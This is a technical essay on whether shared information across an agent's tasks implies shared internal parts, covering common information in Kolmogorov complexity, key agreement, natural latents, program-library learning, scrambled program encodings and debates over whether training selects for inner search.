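Suppose a policy must output the point for one task and the line for another. One program stores the point (u, v) and the slope a. For the first task it prints the point, and for the second it computes the intercept as v − au and prints the slope and intercept. Another program stores the line (a, b) and the point's position u on it. For the first task it computes v as au + b and prints the point, and for the second it prints the line. Both programs take about 3,000 bits plus a few lines of arithmetic, and no program can be much shorter.

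Both programs reuse a 2,000-bit piece. The first program uses its stored point in both tasks and its slope in only one. If a programmer edits the point, both outputs change, and the new line passes through the new point. In the rival program, the stored line affects both tasks. As with the two direction-givers in the town, behaviour alone does not reveal which piece a program stores. The two reused pieces, the point and the line, have no common part of any size.

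The theorem therefore shows that behaviours can share information without having a common part. It does not show that implementations lack modules, since both programs keep the reused piece in one place, where a programmer could find and edit it.

Suppose a designer wants to divide a short program into one shared piece, z, and a private piece for each of two tasks. In *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning*, Milovanov (2018) compares a point and a line with two strings that have the same first half, and derives an inequality that limits how short the three pieces can be. Together they take at least 4n − K(z)/3 bits or 5n − K(z) bits, whichever is smaller, up to a logarithmic error. The table gives the results for n = 1,000.

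| Shared piece (bits) | Shortest total for the overlapping strings (bits) | Total for the point and the line, at least (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,667 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

A shared piece of 1,000 bits is enough to make the program for the overlapping strings as short as possible, but the point and the line need a shared piece of at least 2,000 bits, the length of one task's entire output. Pressure for shortness therefore favours a program that uses the complete answer to one task to produce the answer to the other.

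A more even layout is possible if the program can be longer. When the size of the field is a perfect square, as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is, Chernov and colleagues show how to sort the 2³⁰⁰⁰ pairs of a point and a line through it into 2¹⁵⁰⁰ families, each involving only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines. A program can store the name of the family in 1,500 bits, then pick out the point with 1,000 bits and the line with another 1,000. The total of 3,500 bits matches the bound in the table but would exceed a 3,100-bit limit on the program's length.

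### How special the example is

A random point on a line in a finite plane is an odd model for anything a robot does. A robot's tasks concern one world, and its behaviour on any one of them may reveal much of that world. In a maze without loops, for instance, only one route connects any two squares, so a record that lists the next move from every square reveals every passage, whatever the destination. The whole map is then a common part of all the records.

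This does not hold when the maze has loops, because each record then omits some passages, and someone who has only one record cannot tell which of its passages also appear in another. Two such records may be more like a string and its noisy copy than like two overlapping strings. The size of their common part would depend on how much of the maze one can work out from either record alone.

Muchnik also gives good evidence that the gap is not limited to points and lines. He proves that pairs without a full common part exist for almost any complexities and any proportion of shared information. He also proves that every sufficiently complex string has a partner of about the same complexity that shares about half its information but has no full common part with it. This includes a robot's record, if it is complex enough. But his proof finds the partner by a procedure that lists strings of low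 complexity, and gives no reason to think the partner would be the record of a task anyone cares about.

The shared fraction can be much larger than a half. Chernov and colleagues consider random orthogonal subspaces, which are higher-dimensional versions of lines through the origin. Two 9-dimensional subspaces of a 19-dimensional space each have a complexity of about 90n bits and share about 81n of them, or 90%. Yet any string that one can compute from each subspace with almost no extra information contains almost no information itself.

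Noisy copies are a more natural case. Razenshteyn (2011) analyses them in *Common information revisited*, using two n-bit strings that differ in a fixed fraction ε of their positions. A sender must deliver one string to each of two recipients, using a common message that goes to both and a separate message for each. If each separate message has τn bits, the common message must have at least n(1 − τ)/(1 − ε) bits when n is large.

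If two n-bit strings differ in 10% of their places, a common part containing all their shared information would allow a common message of 0.531n bits and separate messages of 0.469n bits. But the bound requires a common message of at least 0.59n bits when the separate messages are that short. Razenshteyn shows that such bounds carry over to Kolmogorov complexity for most pairs of this kind. It follows that a string that can be computed from either copy with p bits of help has a complexity of at most about p/ε, which is 10p when ε = 0.1. Two 10,000-bit records would share about 5,310 bits, but with 50 bits of help on each side, one could extract a common string of only about 500 bits.

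This limit is looser than the one for points and lines, but the setting is much more ordinary. A few random errors are enough to destroy a common part. That counts against the objection, but also against treating the common part as the test for a shared component. If two records are imperfect copies of one map, the map accounts for what they share, even though neither record determines it exactly.

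### A random string does not help

The players in the guessing game might ask for a shared codebook, a long random string r unrelated to the point or the line. With r, it might be possible to compute the same string w from either the point or the line, even if neither is enough without r. Copying part of r would not count, so w must contain information that r lacks.

Muchnik and Romashchenko prove that the codebook, which they call a random oracle, gives no real advantage. If w contains α bits beyond those in r, one can also extract a string of about α bits from each side without r. The error in their general theorem may be larger than a logarithm, but it becomes negligible relative to N, the joint complexity of the two strings and r. They conjecture that a logarithmic error is enough, and they know this is true when α is all of the shared information or when the pair is a typical member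 of some set with a short description. A random point on a random line is a typical member of the set of all such pairs, so the logarithmic error bound applies to it.

Their proof considers all the alternatives to r and w that have nearly the same complexities in relation to the original pair. If most of these alternatives have a lot of information in common, a short index can describe it, and this index is the string that one can extract without r. Otherwise, two of the alternatives combine into a new codebook that lets one extract noticeably more than α bits, and the argument repeats with that codebook. Since one cannot extract more information than the two strings share, the first case must eventually occur. Each round triples the error, which is why the general theorem is less precise than the conjecture.

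So for the two-task policy, a large library of random material, written before anyone chose the point and the line, would not turn their shared information into a common part. The theorem applies when each side has to work alone. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (2017) gives a positive result for two sides that can exchange messages.

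## Key agreement and natural latents: when shared information can be recovered

Two people can turn all the information that their strings share into a single string if they can talk to each other. Suppose Alice has a random line and Bob has a random point on it, with coordinates from the field with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ elements. The line and the point share about 1,000 bits but have no common part. Alice announces the slope a of her line. Only one line with that slope passes through Bob's point (u, v), so he can compute its intercept, b = v − au. Now both have the 1,000-bit string b. An eavesdropper who hears the slope learns nothing about the intercept, so Alice and Bob can use b as a secret key.

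In arithmetic modulo 5, Alice might have the line with slope 2 and intercept 1, and Bob the point (3, 2) on that line. Bob hears the slope and computes the intercept as 2 − 2 × 3 = −4, which is 1 modulo 5. For an eavesdropper who hears only the slope, all five intercepts are still equally likely.

### A key for any two strings

Andrei Romashchenko and Marius Zimand prove in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* that for any strings x and y, not only those that come from geometry, a person who has x and a person who has y can agree by public discussion on a key of I(x:y) bits, and no longer, up to a logarithmic error. A key is a string that both people can compute after the discussion, and that has no description much shorter than itself even for someone who has read every message. Both people need to know K(x), K(y) and K(x,y) beforehand,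 and their protocol has a small chance of failing.

The simplest version of the protocol uses random fingerprints. Alice draws a random matrix of 0s and 1s and multiplies x by it modulo 2. The result is the fingerprint, and each of its bits is 1 if a random selection of x's bits contains an odd number of 1s. She sends Bob the matrix and a fingerprint slightly longer than K(x|y). If x is the line and y is the point, K(x|y) is about 1,000 bits, and a fingerprint of 1,010 bits is enough. Bob runs every program of up to 1,000 bits on his point until one outputs a string with the right fingerprint. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ such programs, and a wrong string matches with probability 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰, so the chance of a false match is below one in 500.

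Bob now has Alice's line. Alice and Bob each multiply it by another random matrix to get a key of K(x) − K(x|y), or 1,000, further bits. We can show that the key is secret by counting the bits needed to describe the point and the line together. The pair takes 3,000 bits, even given the random matrices. The fingerprint and the key determine the line, and another 1,000 bits then determine the point. The fingerprint supplies at most 1,010 bits, so the key must supply about 990 bits that the eavesdropper doesn't have.

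Bob's search is generally too slow to be practical, but Romashchenko and Zimand give a polynomial-time version for strings that differ in a limited number of places. They also reduce the message to K(x|y) bits plus a logarithmic term by replacing the matrices with short random seeds.

No conversation can produce a longer key. Without messages, a string that both people can compute has at most I(x:y) bits. Messages could raise this limit only if they increased the information that x and y share. A third string can have this effect. For example, the exclusive-or of two independent strings lets anyone who has one of them work out the other. But each message in a conversation depends only on one person's string and the earlier messages, and Romashchenko and Zimand show that such messages cannot increase what the two strings share.

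Communication succeeds where separate computation fails because it narrows the possibilities in a way both people know about. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines through Bob's point, and he cannot single one out. In the grid of points and lines, all the marked cells belong to one connected block. Once Alice announces the slope, the remaining cells fall into 2¹⁰⁰⁰ separate blocks, one for each line with that slope, because lines with the same slope are parallel. The intercept identifies the block.

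The key depends on what Alice announces. If she had announced the intercept, Bob would have computed the slope, and the key would have been a, which shares no information with b. So the key was not a part already present in both strings. Producing it took a 1,000-bit message, far more than the "almost no extra help" that the definition of a common part allows.

Three people can agree on a key even when no two of them share any information. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each have a random point on the same line. Any two of the points take 4,000 bits to describe, as two unrelated points would, but all three take only 5,000. If each person broadcasts a suitable 1,500 bits, everyone can work out all three points, which leaves 5,000 − 4,500 = 500 bits for a key.

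### Mediators and the price of a key

A mediator is a string or variable that, once known, leaves two others with almost no shared information. Aaron Wyner asked in 1975 how small a mediator can be, and the answer is now called Wyner's common information. Gács and Körner had earlier asked how large a common part can be. The shared information is always at least as large as Gács and Körner's quantity and at most as large as Wyner's.

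For the point and the line, the difference is as large as it could be. In *Common information in well-mixing graphs and applications to information-theoretic cryptography*, Caillat-Grenier, Romashchenko and Zyavgarov (2024) prove that any mediator must contain 1,000 bits beyond the 1,000 that the two strings share. These extra bits concern either the line or the point, and are missing from the other. The smallest mediator therefore has about 2,000 bits, and the line itself is one such mediator. The largest common part has almost no bits, compared with 1,000 bits of shared information and about 2,000 bits in the smallest mediator. This is also why the shortest two-task program had to store one complete output.

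The same theorem shows how much communication a full-length key requires. Given the messages, the point and the line share at most 1,000 bits, and a secret 1,000-bit key accounts for all of them. The messages and the key together are therefore a mediator, so they contain 1,000 bits about one person's string that the other person lacked. Those bits must have come from the messages, because either person can compute the key from the messages and their own string. One person must therefore have sent about 1,000 bits, and the two cannot split the communication equally. If their strings were long series of independent pairs, they could split it equally by swapping roles halfway through.

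A shorter key does not make the conversation much shorter. *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings* (Romashchenko, 2025) reports that the two people must still exchange about 1,000 bits in total, even for a key that is only a small fixed fraction of the full length. But a shorter key may let them split the communication equally, depending on the field. If the size of the field is a perfect square, such as 2¹⁰⁰⁰, each person can send 500 bits and they can agree on a 500-bit key. If it is a prime number of about the same size, an equal split gives them a key of at most about 429 bits.

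That limit follows from the answer to a question from Alexander Shen, who asked whether, for any three strings, there is a string z such that knowing z halves the complexity of each. With one string, z can be its opening bits, since adding bits one at a time must at some point leave half the complexity. With two strings, z can be a piece of one joined to a piece of the other, and a topological argument shows that suitable sizes exist for the pieces. Romashchenko proves that with three strings there may be no such z.

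His three strings are a point, a line through it, and the two together, over a field of prime size. Suppose z leaves 1,000 bits of the point and 1,000 bits of the line unknown, out of 2,000 each. There are then about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates for each. A theorem by Sophie Stevens and Frank de Zeeuw implies that the point lies on the line in at most about 2¹⁴⁶⁷ of the candidate pairs. So z leaves at most 1,467 of the pair's 3,000 bits unknown, which is less than half.

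When the size of the field is a perfect square, z can leave exactly 1,500 bits, as the name of one of Chernov and colleagues' families does. A program for both tasks with two private pieces of 1,000 bits each then needs a shared piece of only 1,500 bits, compared with at least 1,533 over a prime field. The difference is small but grows in proportion to the length of the strings. The complexities of the point, the line and the pair are the same over both fields, so they do not determine how few bits are needed when a program is divided into shared and private pieces.

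### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for a variable that is both a mediator and a common part. They imagine two agents who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent (not directly observed) variables. Each agent's latent variable is a mediator because it accounts for everything the observations have in common. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that her latent variable is a function of the other's, whichever one the other agent uses.

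Her variable must also be a "redund", their word for a variable that each observation alone determines. They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable region of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region gives almost no information about the state of a distant one.

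In the guessing game where two players see values from 0 to 3, the name of the block ("2", "3", or "low" for a 0 or a 1) is an exact natural latent if the players' values are independent within the low block. Either player can work out the block from their own value, and given the block, the two values are independent. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if the variables are independent within every block of the grid. Under the same condition, Gács and Körner's common information equals the shared information, and so does Wyner's.

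The fair coin toss X₁ and its noisy copy X₂, which differ 10% of the time, have no exact natural latent. One possible mediator is a hidden fair toss W. If X₁ and X₂ are each noisy copies of W, with independent error rates of about 5.3%, they differ 10% of the time.

| Candidate | Information X₁ and X₂ still share, given the candidate (bits) | Uncertainty about the candidate after seeing one toss, at most (bits) |
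|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 |
| X₁ itself | 0 | 0.469 |
| The hidden toss W | 0 | 0.298 |

A natural latent would have zeros in both columns. The hidden toss comes closest, but its error is still more than half of the information the tosses share.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem allows for such errors. Let Λ be a mediator that leaves the observations with at most ε_med bits of shared information. Let Λ′ be a redund about which each observation leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty. Then the uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ is

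H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Suppose someone knows Λ but is still unsure about Λ′. Seeing either X₁ or X₂ alone would remove nearly all of that uncertainty, and the two redundancy errors account for the rest. X₁ and X₂ therefore share nearly all of the missing information even when Λ is known, and the total information they share in that case is at most ε_med bits.

Two natural latents of the same observations are both mediators and redunds, so the theorem applies in both directions and each nearly determines the other. If all the errors are 0.05 bits, knowing one leaves at most 0.15 bits of uncertainty about the other. No weaker conditions would guarantee this. X₁ and X₂ are each trivially mediators, so the other agent could always use either one as its latent variable. A variable that is a function of every mediator must therefore be a function of each observation.

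The theorem also holds for individual strings. If m is a candidate mediator for x and y, and z is a candidate common part, then

K(z|m) ≤ K(z|x) + K(z|y) + I(x:y|m) + O(log n).

This has the same three error terms, plus the usual logarithmic term. Romashchenko and Zimand had already used an inequality of this form to prove an upper bound on the length of a key. A post titled *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem and notes that it carries over almost unchanged to Kolmogorov complexity.

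The conditions are harder to meet with continuous quantities. In an example by Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The bias is an exact mediator. The median of a batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, is nearly a redund, because seeing the other batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. But the median is not a natural latent, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits if every bias is equally likely beforehand, and the median accounts for less than one bit of that.

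The bias does better on the looser test in *calculating natural latents via resampling*, which requires only that each observation give about as much information about the latent variable as all the observations do together. A second batch of flips adds about half a bit to what the first reveals about the bias. Longer batches do not reduce this half-bit error, but they share more information, about 8.9 bits with a million flips in each, so the error becomes a smaller fraction of the shared information.

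Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a latent variable passes this looser test, some other variable passes the strict one. Their early proof failed, and Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general form of a conjecture that might have repaired it. A later proof uses a different approach.

### What a set of task behaviours would need

The information shared by many task behaviours counts as one thing only if some string z can be computed from each record with almost no extra information and, once z is known, describing the records together saves almost nothing over describing them separately.

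The policy itself is a mediator, so finding one is easy. In the invented maze, a record adds only its 14-bit destination to the policy, so two records can share at most about 14 bits that are not already in the policy. Computing z from each record is harder. If the policy has no shorter description, an 8,000-bit record leaves at least 4,000 bits of the policy unknown, so z cannot be the whole policy.

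In a maze without loops, the map meets both conditions because each record is enough to recover the map and adds only a destination to it. If the maze has loops, one record may not be enough.

Grouping the tasks can help. *calculating natural latents via resampling* recommends this for a biased die, where one roll gives little information about the bias but 500 rolls give a lot. Grouping can make a large difference even without noise. Suppose a policy stores a line and outputs a different random point on it for each task. The points for two tasks share no information, and one point leaves 1,000 of the line's 2,000 bits unknown, but any two points determine the line. If we group four tasks into two pairs, each pair determines the line, and the pairs share nothing else given the line. The line is therefore a natural latent of the pairs.

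Grouping also deals with random errors. Suppose each record is a copy of a 10,000-bit map with 5.3% of its bits wrong, so two records differ in about 10% of their bits. Two such records have no common part as large as the map. But if the errors are independent, a majority vote over 15 records gets every bit of the map right more than 99% of the time. With two groups of 15 tasks, the map is therefore very nearly a natural latent. Errors shared by many records would not cancel, so z would have to include them.

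When such a z exists, any piece of a program that mediates between the two groups must contain nearly all the information in z. This rules out the ambiguity of the two-task policy, in which the reused piece could be either the point or the line. But the program may still store z in more than one place. For example, in a maze without loops, a table of moves contains the whole map once for every destination, so an engineer who moves a wall has to correct every copy.

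## Shortest programs: what an interface costs and why parts can be scrambled

A limit on a program's length discourages repeated copies of the same information, such as copies of a map inside a table of moves. But a program that keeps a single copy needs extra bits to refer to it, so sharing does not always make a program shorter. Even when it does, the shortest program need not keep its parts in a recognisable form.

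### When sharing saves bits

Suppose several tasks need the same piece of code, which is L bits long. A program that writes the piece out k times spends kL bits. A program that writes it once spends L bits on the piece, h bits on a definition that names it and marks where it begins and ends, and c bits on each call, for a total of

L + h + kc.

A call has to name the piece and supply its inputs. Naming one function in a library of 1,024 takes 10 bits. A call to the town's route-finder also has to give a start and a destination, which take about 10 bits each, so 30 bits is a reasonable value for c. The table uses this value and a 20-bit definition.

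| What the tasks need | Without sharing (bits) | With one shared piece (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A 200-bit piece, used 5 times | 1,000 | 370 |
| A 40-bit piece, used 2 times | 80 | 120 |
| A 40-bit piece, used 7 times | 280 | 270 |
| 5 special cases of the 200-bit piece, at 50 bits each | 250 | 370 |
| 12 special cases of the 200-bit piece, at 50 bits each | 600 | 580 |

Sharing the 200-bit piece makes the program much shorter. Sharing the 40-bit piece saves only 10 bits per use, so the program must use it more than six times to make up for the 60 bits that the piece and its definition take up. Sharing a piece of 30 bits or fewer never makes the program shorter.

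The last two rows concern tasks that do not need the full generality of the 200-bit piece. If each special case can be written directly in 50 bits, five specialised pieces are shorter than one general piece with five calls. The general piece is shorter once there are twelve tasks. Wentworth's claim that compactness favours a few general pieces over many specialised ones therefore holds only if there are enough tasks or the special cases are long.

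In theorems about Kolmogorov complexity, h and c disappear into the error term, but for small pieces they can decide whether sharing pays.

A piece that saves bits may still not be a module. The quantity c measures the length of the call, not the amount of information that passes through it when the program runs. A ten-bit call can start a routine that reads and rewrites the whole memory, which is as wide an interface as a program can have. A program can also save the bits without making any calls, by storing one copy of the piece and writing it into all five places before it starts work. The stored program is short, but an engineer who finds a fault in the running program has to correct five copies.

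### Libraries that compression builds

Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, have built systems that carry out this calculation. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that learns a library of functions while it solves tasks. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) writes its objective as minimising

L(library) + Σ L(programᵢ | library),

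the length of the library plus the length of each task's program, given the library. In the first row of the table, the library takes 220 bits and the five calls take 150.

In each round, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks, rewrites the solutions to expose shared code, and adds functions to the library if they reduce the total length. It also trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need.

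The rewriting is necessary because shared code is often hard to see. For example, one early program doubles every number in a list, and another subtracts one from every number. Each does its arithmetic inside its own loop. Once DreamCoder separates the loop from the arithmetic, both programs contain the same function, "map", which applies any given operation to each element of a list. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite these programs, and DreamCoder stores them all in a data structure with a million nodes.

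DreamCoder builds later functions from earlier ones. In list-processing tasks, it first learned to filter a list, then used the filter to find the largest element, used that function to find the nth largest, and used that one to sort. A typical sorting program makes five calls to the learned library. Written in the original language, the same program has 32 calls, and finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

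In a separate experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder only recursion and some basic operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. It solved all 20 of its introductory programming tasks in about five days and built a library much like that of modern functional programming. In another experiment, it learned equations for 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It added a general inverse-square law to its library and used it for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force.

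The libraries also helped with new tasks. When DreamCoder had to draw pictures or build towers of blocks, it solved nearly all of the tasks held back from training. None of the comparison systems, including a version that could not add functions, solved more than 60%. Across all domains, deeper libraries correlated with more solved tasks (0.79), though both also tend to increase as training continues.

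*VeriBase* (2026) describes several successors. Stitch finds shared functions more efficiently. LILO combines Stitch with a language model that helps write the programs, and it documents the functions automatically. LEGO-Prover and DreamProver build libraries of lemmas rather than functions. A lemma also has an interface, because other proofs can use its statement without repeating its proof.

*ReLay* (2026), a system for designing analog circuits, adds one function per round and stops when no candidate would save any tokens. For each blank in a pattern, it can either keep a parameter that every call has to fill in or fix a value that occurs in at least three programs. Fixing a value shortens each call but makes the function less general. The last two rows of the table show this trade-off.

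These systems can count how often a function would be used in their existing programs, but not in future ones. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies learners who have to form abstractions before they know what tasks are coming. A 40-bit piece with two uses so far is worth defining only if the learner expects at least five more.

Library learning is good evidence that pressure for shortness can produce named, reusable parts, but the form of those parts comes from the programming language. DreamCoder writes its programs in a lambda calculus, a language built from functions that take arguments and return values, and it shares code between tasks by adding functions to a library. Every part it adds is therefore a function, and compression determines only which functions it adds.

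### Scrambled parts

A more permissive language allows other arrangements that are just as short. Suppose a program stores two 1,000-bit strings, A and B. It uses A, a map of the east side of town, for one task and B, a map of the west side, for another. Let C be their exclusive-or, A ⊕ B. If A starts with 1100 and B starts with 1010, then C starts with 0110.

An engineer now replaces A with C. The program can still recover A, because C ⊕ B = A. It stores 2,000 bits, as before, plus a short instruction for recovering A.

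If A and B are random and independent, then so are C and B. Each value of the pair (A, B) corresponds to exactly one value of (C, B), so if all values of (A, B) are equally likely, all values of (C, B) are too. C and B also share almost no information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Together they determine A and B, so they take about 2,000 bits to describe, and neither can take much more than 1,000 bits on its own.

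A and C are also independent of each other. Any two of the three strings determine the third, and it is impossible to tell from the strings which two the program originally stored. The number of possibilities grows very quickly with more pieces. Ten random pieces can be recovered from about 10²³ sets of ten exclusive-or combinations, and specifying one of these sets takes at most 100 bits.

The scrambled program is slightly longer because it needs a recovery instruction, but this disadvantage depends on the language. If the basic instruction for reading memory combined two locations by exclusive-or, the plain program would need extra code instead.

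Scrambling does change the effects of editing the program. In the original version, editing B affects only the western map. The scrambled version uses B to compute A, so an engineer who edits B to close a western street also changes the eastern map. B now has a causal effect on both tasks, so it meets the definition of reuse, even though the two maps have no information in common. Finding a stored string that affects several tasks therefore doesn't show that the tasks share anything.

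### Algorithmic independence as a test

Following Janzing and Schölkopf, *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* defines a system as modular if the programs for its separate mechanisms share no algorithmic information. An engineer should then be able to change one mechanism without adjusting the others. C and B meet this definition, but changing only the western map requires editing both.

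The test can identify the original parts if they are compressible. Suppose the eastern map is a regular grid, so that A is 1,000 bits long but has a complexity of only 300, while B is random. A and B share no information. C and B each have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but their joint complexity is only 1,300, so they share about 700. Independence therefore favours the original division. However, the shortest program would store the grid in 300 bits. Exclusive-or could then scramble those bits with part of B without creating any dependence, so the test is least useful for the most compact programs.

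The paper starts from a known division, with one mechanism for each action, so it does not have to find the parts. Because algorithmic information is incomputable, the paper replaces the independence condition with a check on the causal structure of the learning algorithm. Given the mechanisms and the record of the agent's decisions, the corrections that training makes to different mechanisms must not depend on a common hidden variable. Policy-gradient methods fail because they normalise the probabilities of all the actions, and the normalising term affects every correction. Some methods that learn the value of each action one step at a time pass if no two states in an episode lead to the same next state.

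The paper tests this on small tasks in which the agent has to change one decision in a short sequence it has already learned. A method that passes the check, with separate weights for each action, was up to 13.9 times more efficient at adapting than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. It also adapted faster than a version of PPO with a separate network for each action, which suggests that separate storage is not enough. But these two methods did about equally well when the agents went back to an earlier task, so separate storage may be most of what prevents forgetting.

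These experiments are evidence that independent parts are easier to change. They don't provide a way to find a policy's parts when nobody has divided it in advance.

### Scrambling while the program runs

One might object that scrambling hides the parts only when the program isn't running. To use the eastern map, the program has to compute A, so anyone watching its memory would see the map.

When the program needs a fact about one street, it can compute the relevant bit of C ⊕ B, use it and discard it, so the whole map need not appear at once. But all such queries then go through the same instruction, which takes a street's number and returns a fact about that street. This instruction is an interface, and an observer who recorded enough of its answers could reconstruct the map.

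Further scrambling can remove this interface, but it takes more computation. Suppose the program needs to know whether two streets are both open, which is the product a₁a₂ of two bits of A. Since a₁ = c₁ ⊕ b₁ and a₂ = c₂ ⊕ b₂, the product is

a₁a₂ = (c₁c₂ ⊕ b₁b₂) ⊕ (c₁b₂ ⊕ b₁c₂).

The program can compute the two expressions in brackets and store them separately. It never computes a₁ or a₂, and even the answer stays scrambled, but it needs four multiplications instead of one.

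Alex Flint's construction, in the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, applies a similar idea to a whole agent. His loop adjusts a plan to suit randomly drawn world models, weighted by how well they fit the data, without storing a best one. Suppose there are two models, one that puts the exit on the left, with weight 0.9, and one that puts it on the right, with weight 0.1. Each round pushes the plan left with strength 0.9 and right with strength 0.1. The net push is the same as if the agent had first worked out that the exit was on the left with 90% probability. But the loop discards the weights and computes them again in the next round.

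This repetition can take a lot of computation. Suppose the agent has 10,000 observations. A conventional agent that scores each of 1,000 candidate models once makes 10 million comparisons between a model and an observation. A loop that draws 50 models in each of 1,000 rounds makes 500 million.

In a later comment, Flint argued that the best agents can't all have separate modelling and planning, because each agent that does has an equally good entangled counterpart. But the entangled agent reaches the same plan only in the limit of unlimited time. His argument supports the view that agents can perform well without separation, but it leaves open whether they can do so with limited computation.

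Another of Flint's examples suggests that it might. A computer deploys simple robots and each day makes more copies of those that did best the day before. It is hard to say where this system has a world model or a planner. Engineers can speed it up by training a predictor on videos of the robots, then searching for robot policies that do well in its predictions. The faster system has an obvious world model, the predictor, and an obvious planner, the search. But human engineers chose this design, and Flint suspects it is only one of several that would work.

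### Distance from a reference agent

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* uses an undefined "degree of agent structure" in the theorem it aims for. One proposal is to choose a program that is clearly an agent and count the bits needed to describe how to turn it into the policy in question. By this measure, a policy that differs from the chosen program in only a few places would be very close to it.

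Exclusive-or scrambling hardly affects this distance, since a short instruction turns the plain program into the scrambled one. This helps if we want a scrambled agent to count as an agent, but it also lets lookup tables count. In the town, let the reference agent be the program with the route-finder and the list of streets. Adding the instruction "run this for every pair of junctions and write down the turns" produces the whole two-million-bit table, so the table is very close to the agent. The same route-finder with a list of streets from another town is about 40,000 bits away. By this measure, a table with no planner is therefore more agent-like than a program with the same planner as the reference agent.

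Limiting the time for the conversion would help with the table, because producing it takes 999,000 runs of the route-finder, but it would not help detect exclusive-or scrambling, which takes a single pass through the memory.

Another problem is that the distance between two short algorithms is always small, even when they work very differently. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* compares quicksort, which splits a list around a chosen element and then sorts each side, with insertion sort, which moves one element at a time into its place. Each takes about ten lines of code, so the distance between them can't be more than about ten lines.

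The post suggests translating every sorting program into a formal language that has exactly one program for each algorithm. The translation might preserve features such as running time, memory use and the order of comparisons and swaps. In a comment, its author adds that two versions of quicksort in different programming styles should be at distance zero from each other. The post notes that the translation may be uncomputable, and that the result could be a tautology if the translation builds in the properties one hoped to infer.

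A counting argument gives the distance proposal some support. Very few programs of a given length behave like an agent, so a policy that does and is only slightly longer than the reference agent may well be a variation on it. If unscrambling takes a 20-bit instruction, any one scrambled version is about a million times rarer than the plain version among programs of the same length. But there are many ways to scramble a program, so the argument would also need a limit on how common scrambled versions are in total.

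### What training selects for

Compactness matters only if the process that produces a policy selects for it. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, argues that neural network training largely does not. Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time, so it favours search even when search is impractically slow. For example, one of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it happens to be in order.

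Training, by contrast, fixes the amount of computation and looks for the weights that make the best use of it. In Vendrov's illustration, the network has 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Computation and memory used to evaluate many candidate plans can't also be used to run a better policy. He thinks training might well produce a diffuse collection of heuristics.

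Some of the disagreement is about words, since Vendrov uses "search" only for processes that evaluate multiple candidates, which Wentworth's definition does not require. Vendrov also accepts that search may still work better in environments with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes. He thinks evolution is another exception, because the limited room in a genome favours short descriptions.

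A fixed limit on computation also affects the case for separate parts. Unscrambling takes computation, so the limit should make elaborate scrambling less likely, just as it makes search less likely. The limit also affects reuse. A network can use the same weights for different tasks without extra copies, because it runs the tasks at different times. But if a single task needs the same operation twice in a row, a network without loops needs two copies of it in different layers.

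For this reason, Vendrov accepted one of Wentworth's replies only for recurrent networks, which can pass their results through the same weights again. Wentworth had argued that a reusable search process saves space because search breaks problems into smaller problems of the same type. Vendrov noted that transformers, the dominant architecture, lack such loops. However, a transformer that writes out its intermediate steps applies the same weights again for each new word, so Vendrov's objection is weaker for models that reason in text.

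Wentworth also replied that a general method, problem relaxation, can generate heuristics for many different problems. It drops some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the original one. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps decide which passage to try first. Vendrov called this reply a strong argument and did not restrict it to recurrent networks. Overall, Wentworth's post persuaded him that training was considerably more likely to produce efficient search algorithms than he had thought, despite the computation they need.

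He still rejected the argument from compactness. In Wentworth's version, a policy that depends on fewer weights leaves more of them free to vary, so it occupies a larger share of the possible settings and training is more likely to find it. In a network with 100 one-bit weights, a policy that fixes 60 of them is compatible with 2⁴⁰ settings, while one that fixes 80 is compatible with 2²⁰.

Vendrov's counterexample is a network consisting of a single square matrix. Almost every random matrix is invertible, and the network's behaviour generally has no shorter description than the matrix itself. Each of the simpler, non-invertible behaviours has more versions than any invertible one, but even together they are so rare that the pressure towards short descriptions is negligible. He instead attributes generalisation to weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

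Lucius Bushnaq replied under Wentworth's post that small weights and low complexity might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov agreed that such an equivalence would matter a great deal to his view. According to Bushnaq's calculations, networks with fewer and smaller independent features tolerate larger changes to their weights before performance suffers, so training should find them more easily. He also expected a penalty on large weights to limit the information that passes between parts of the network, which should reduce the number of features. He had not formalised this last step, and he wasn't sure that his measure of complexity was Kolmogorov's.

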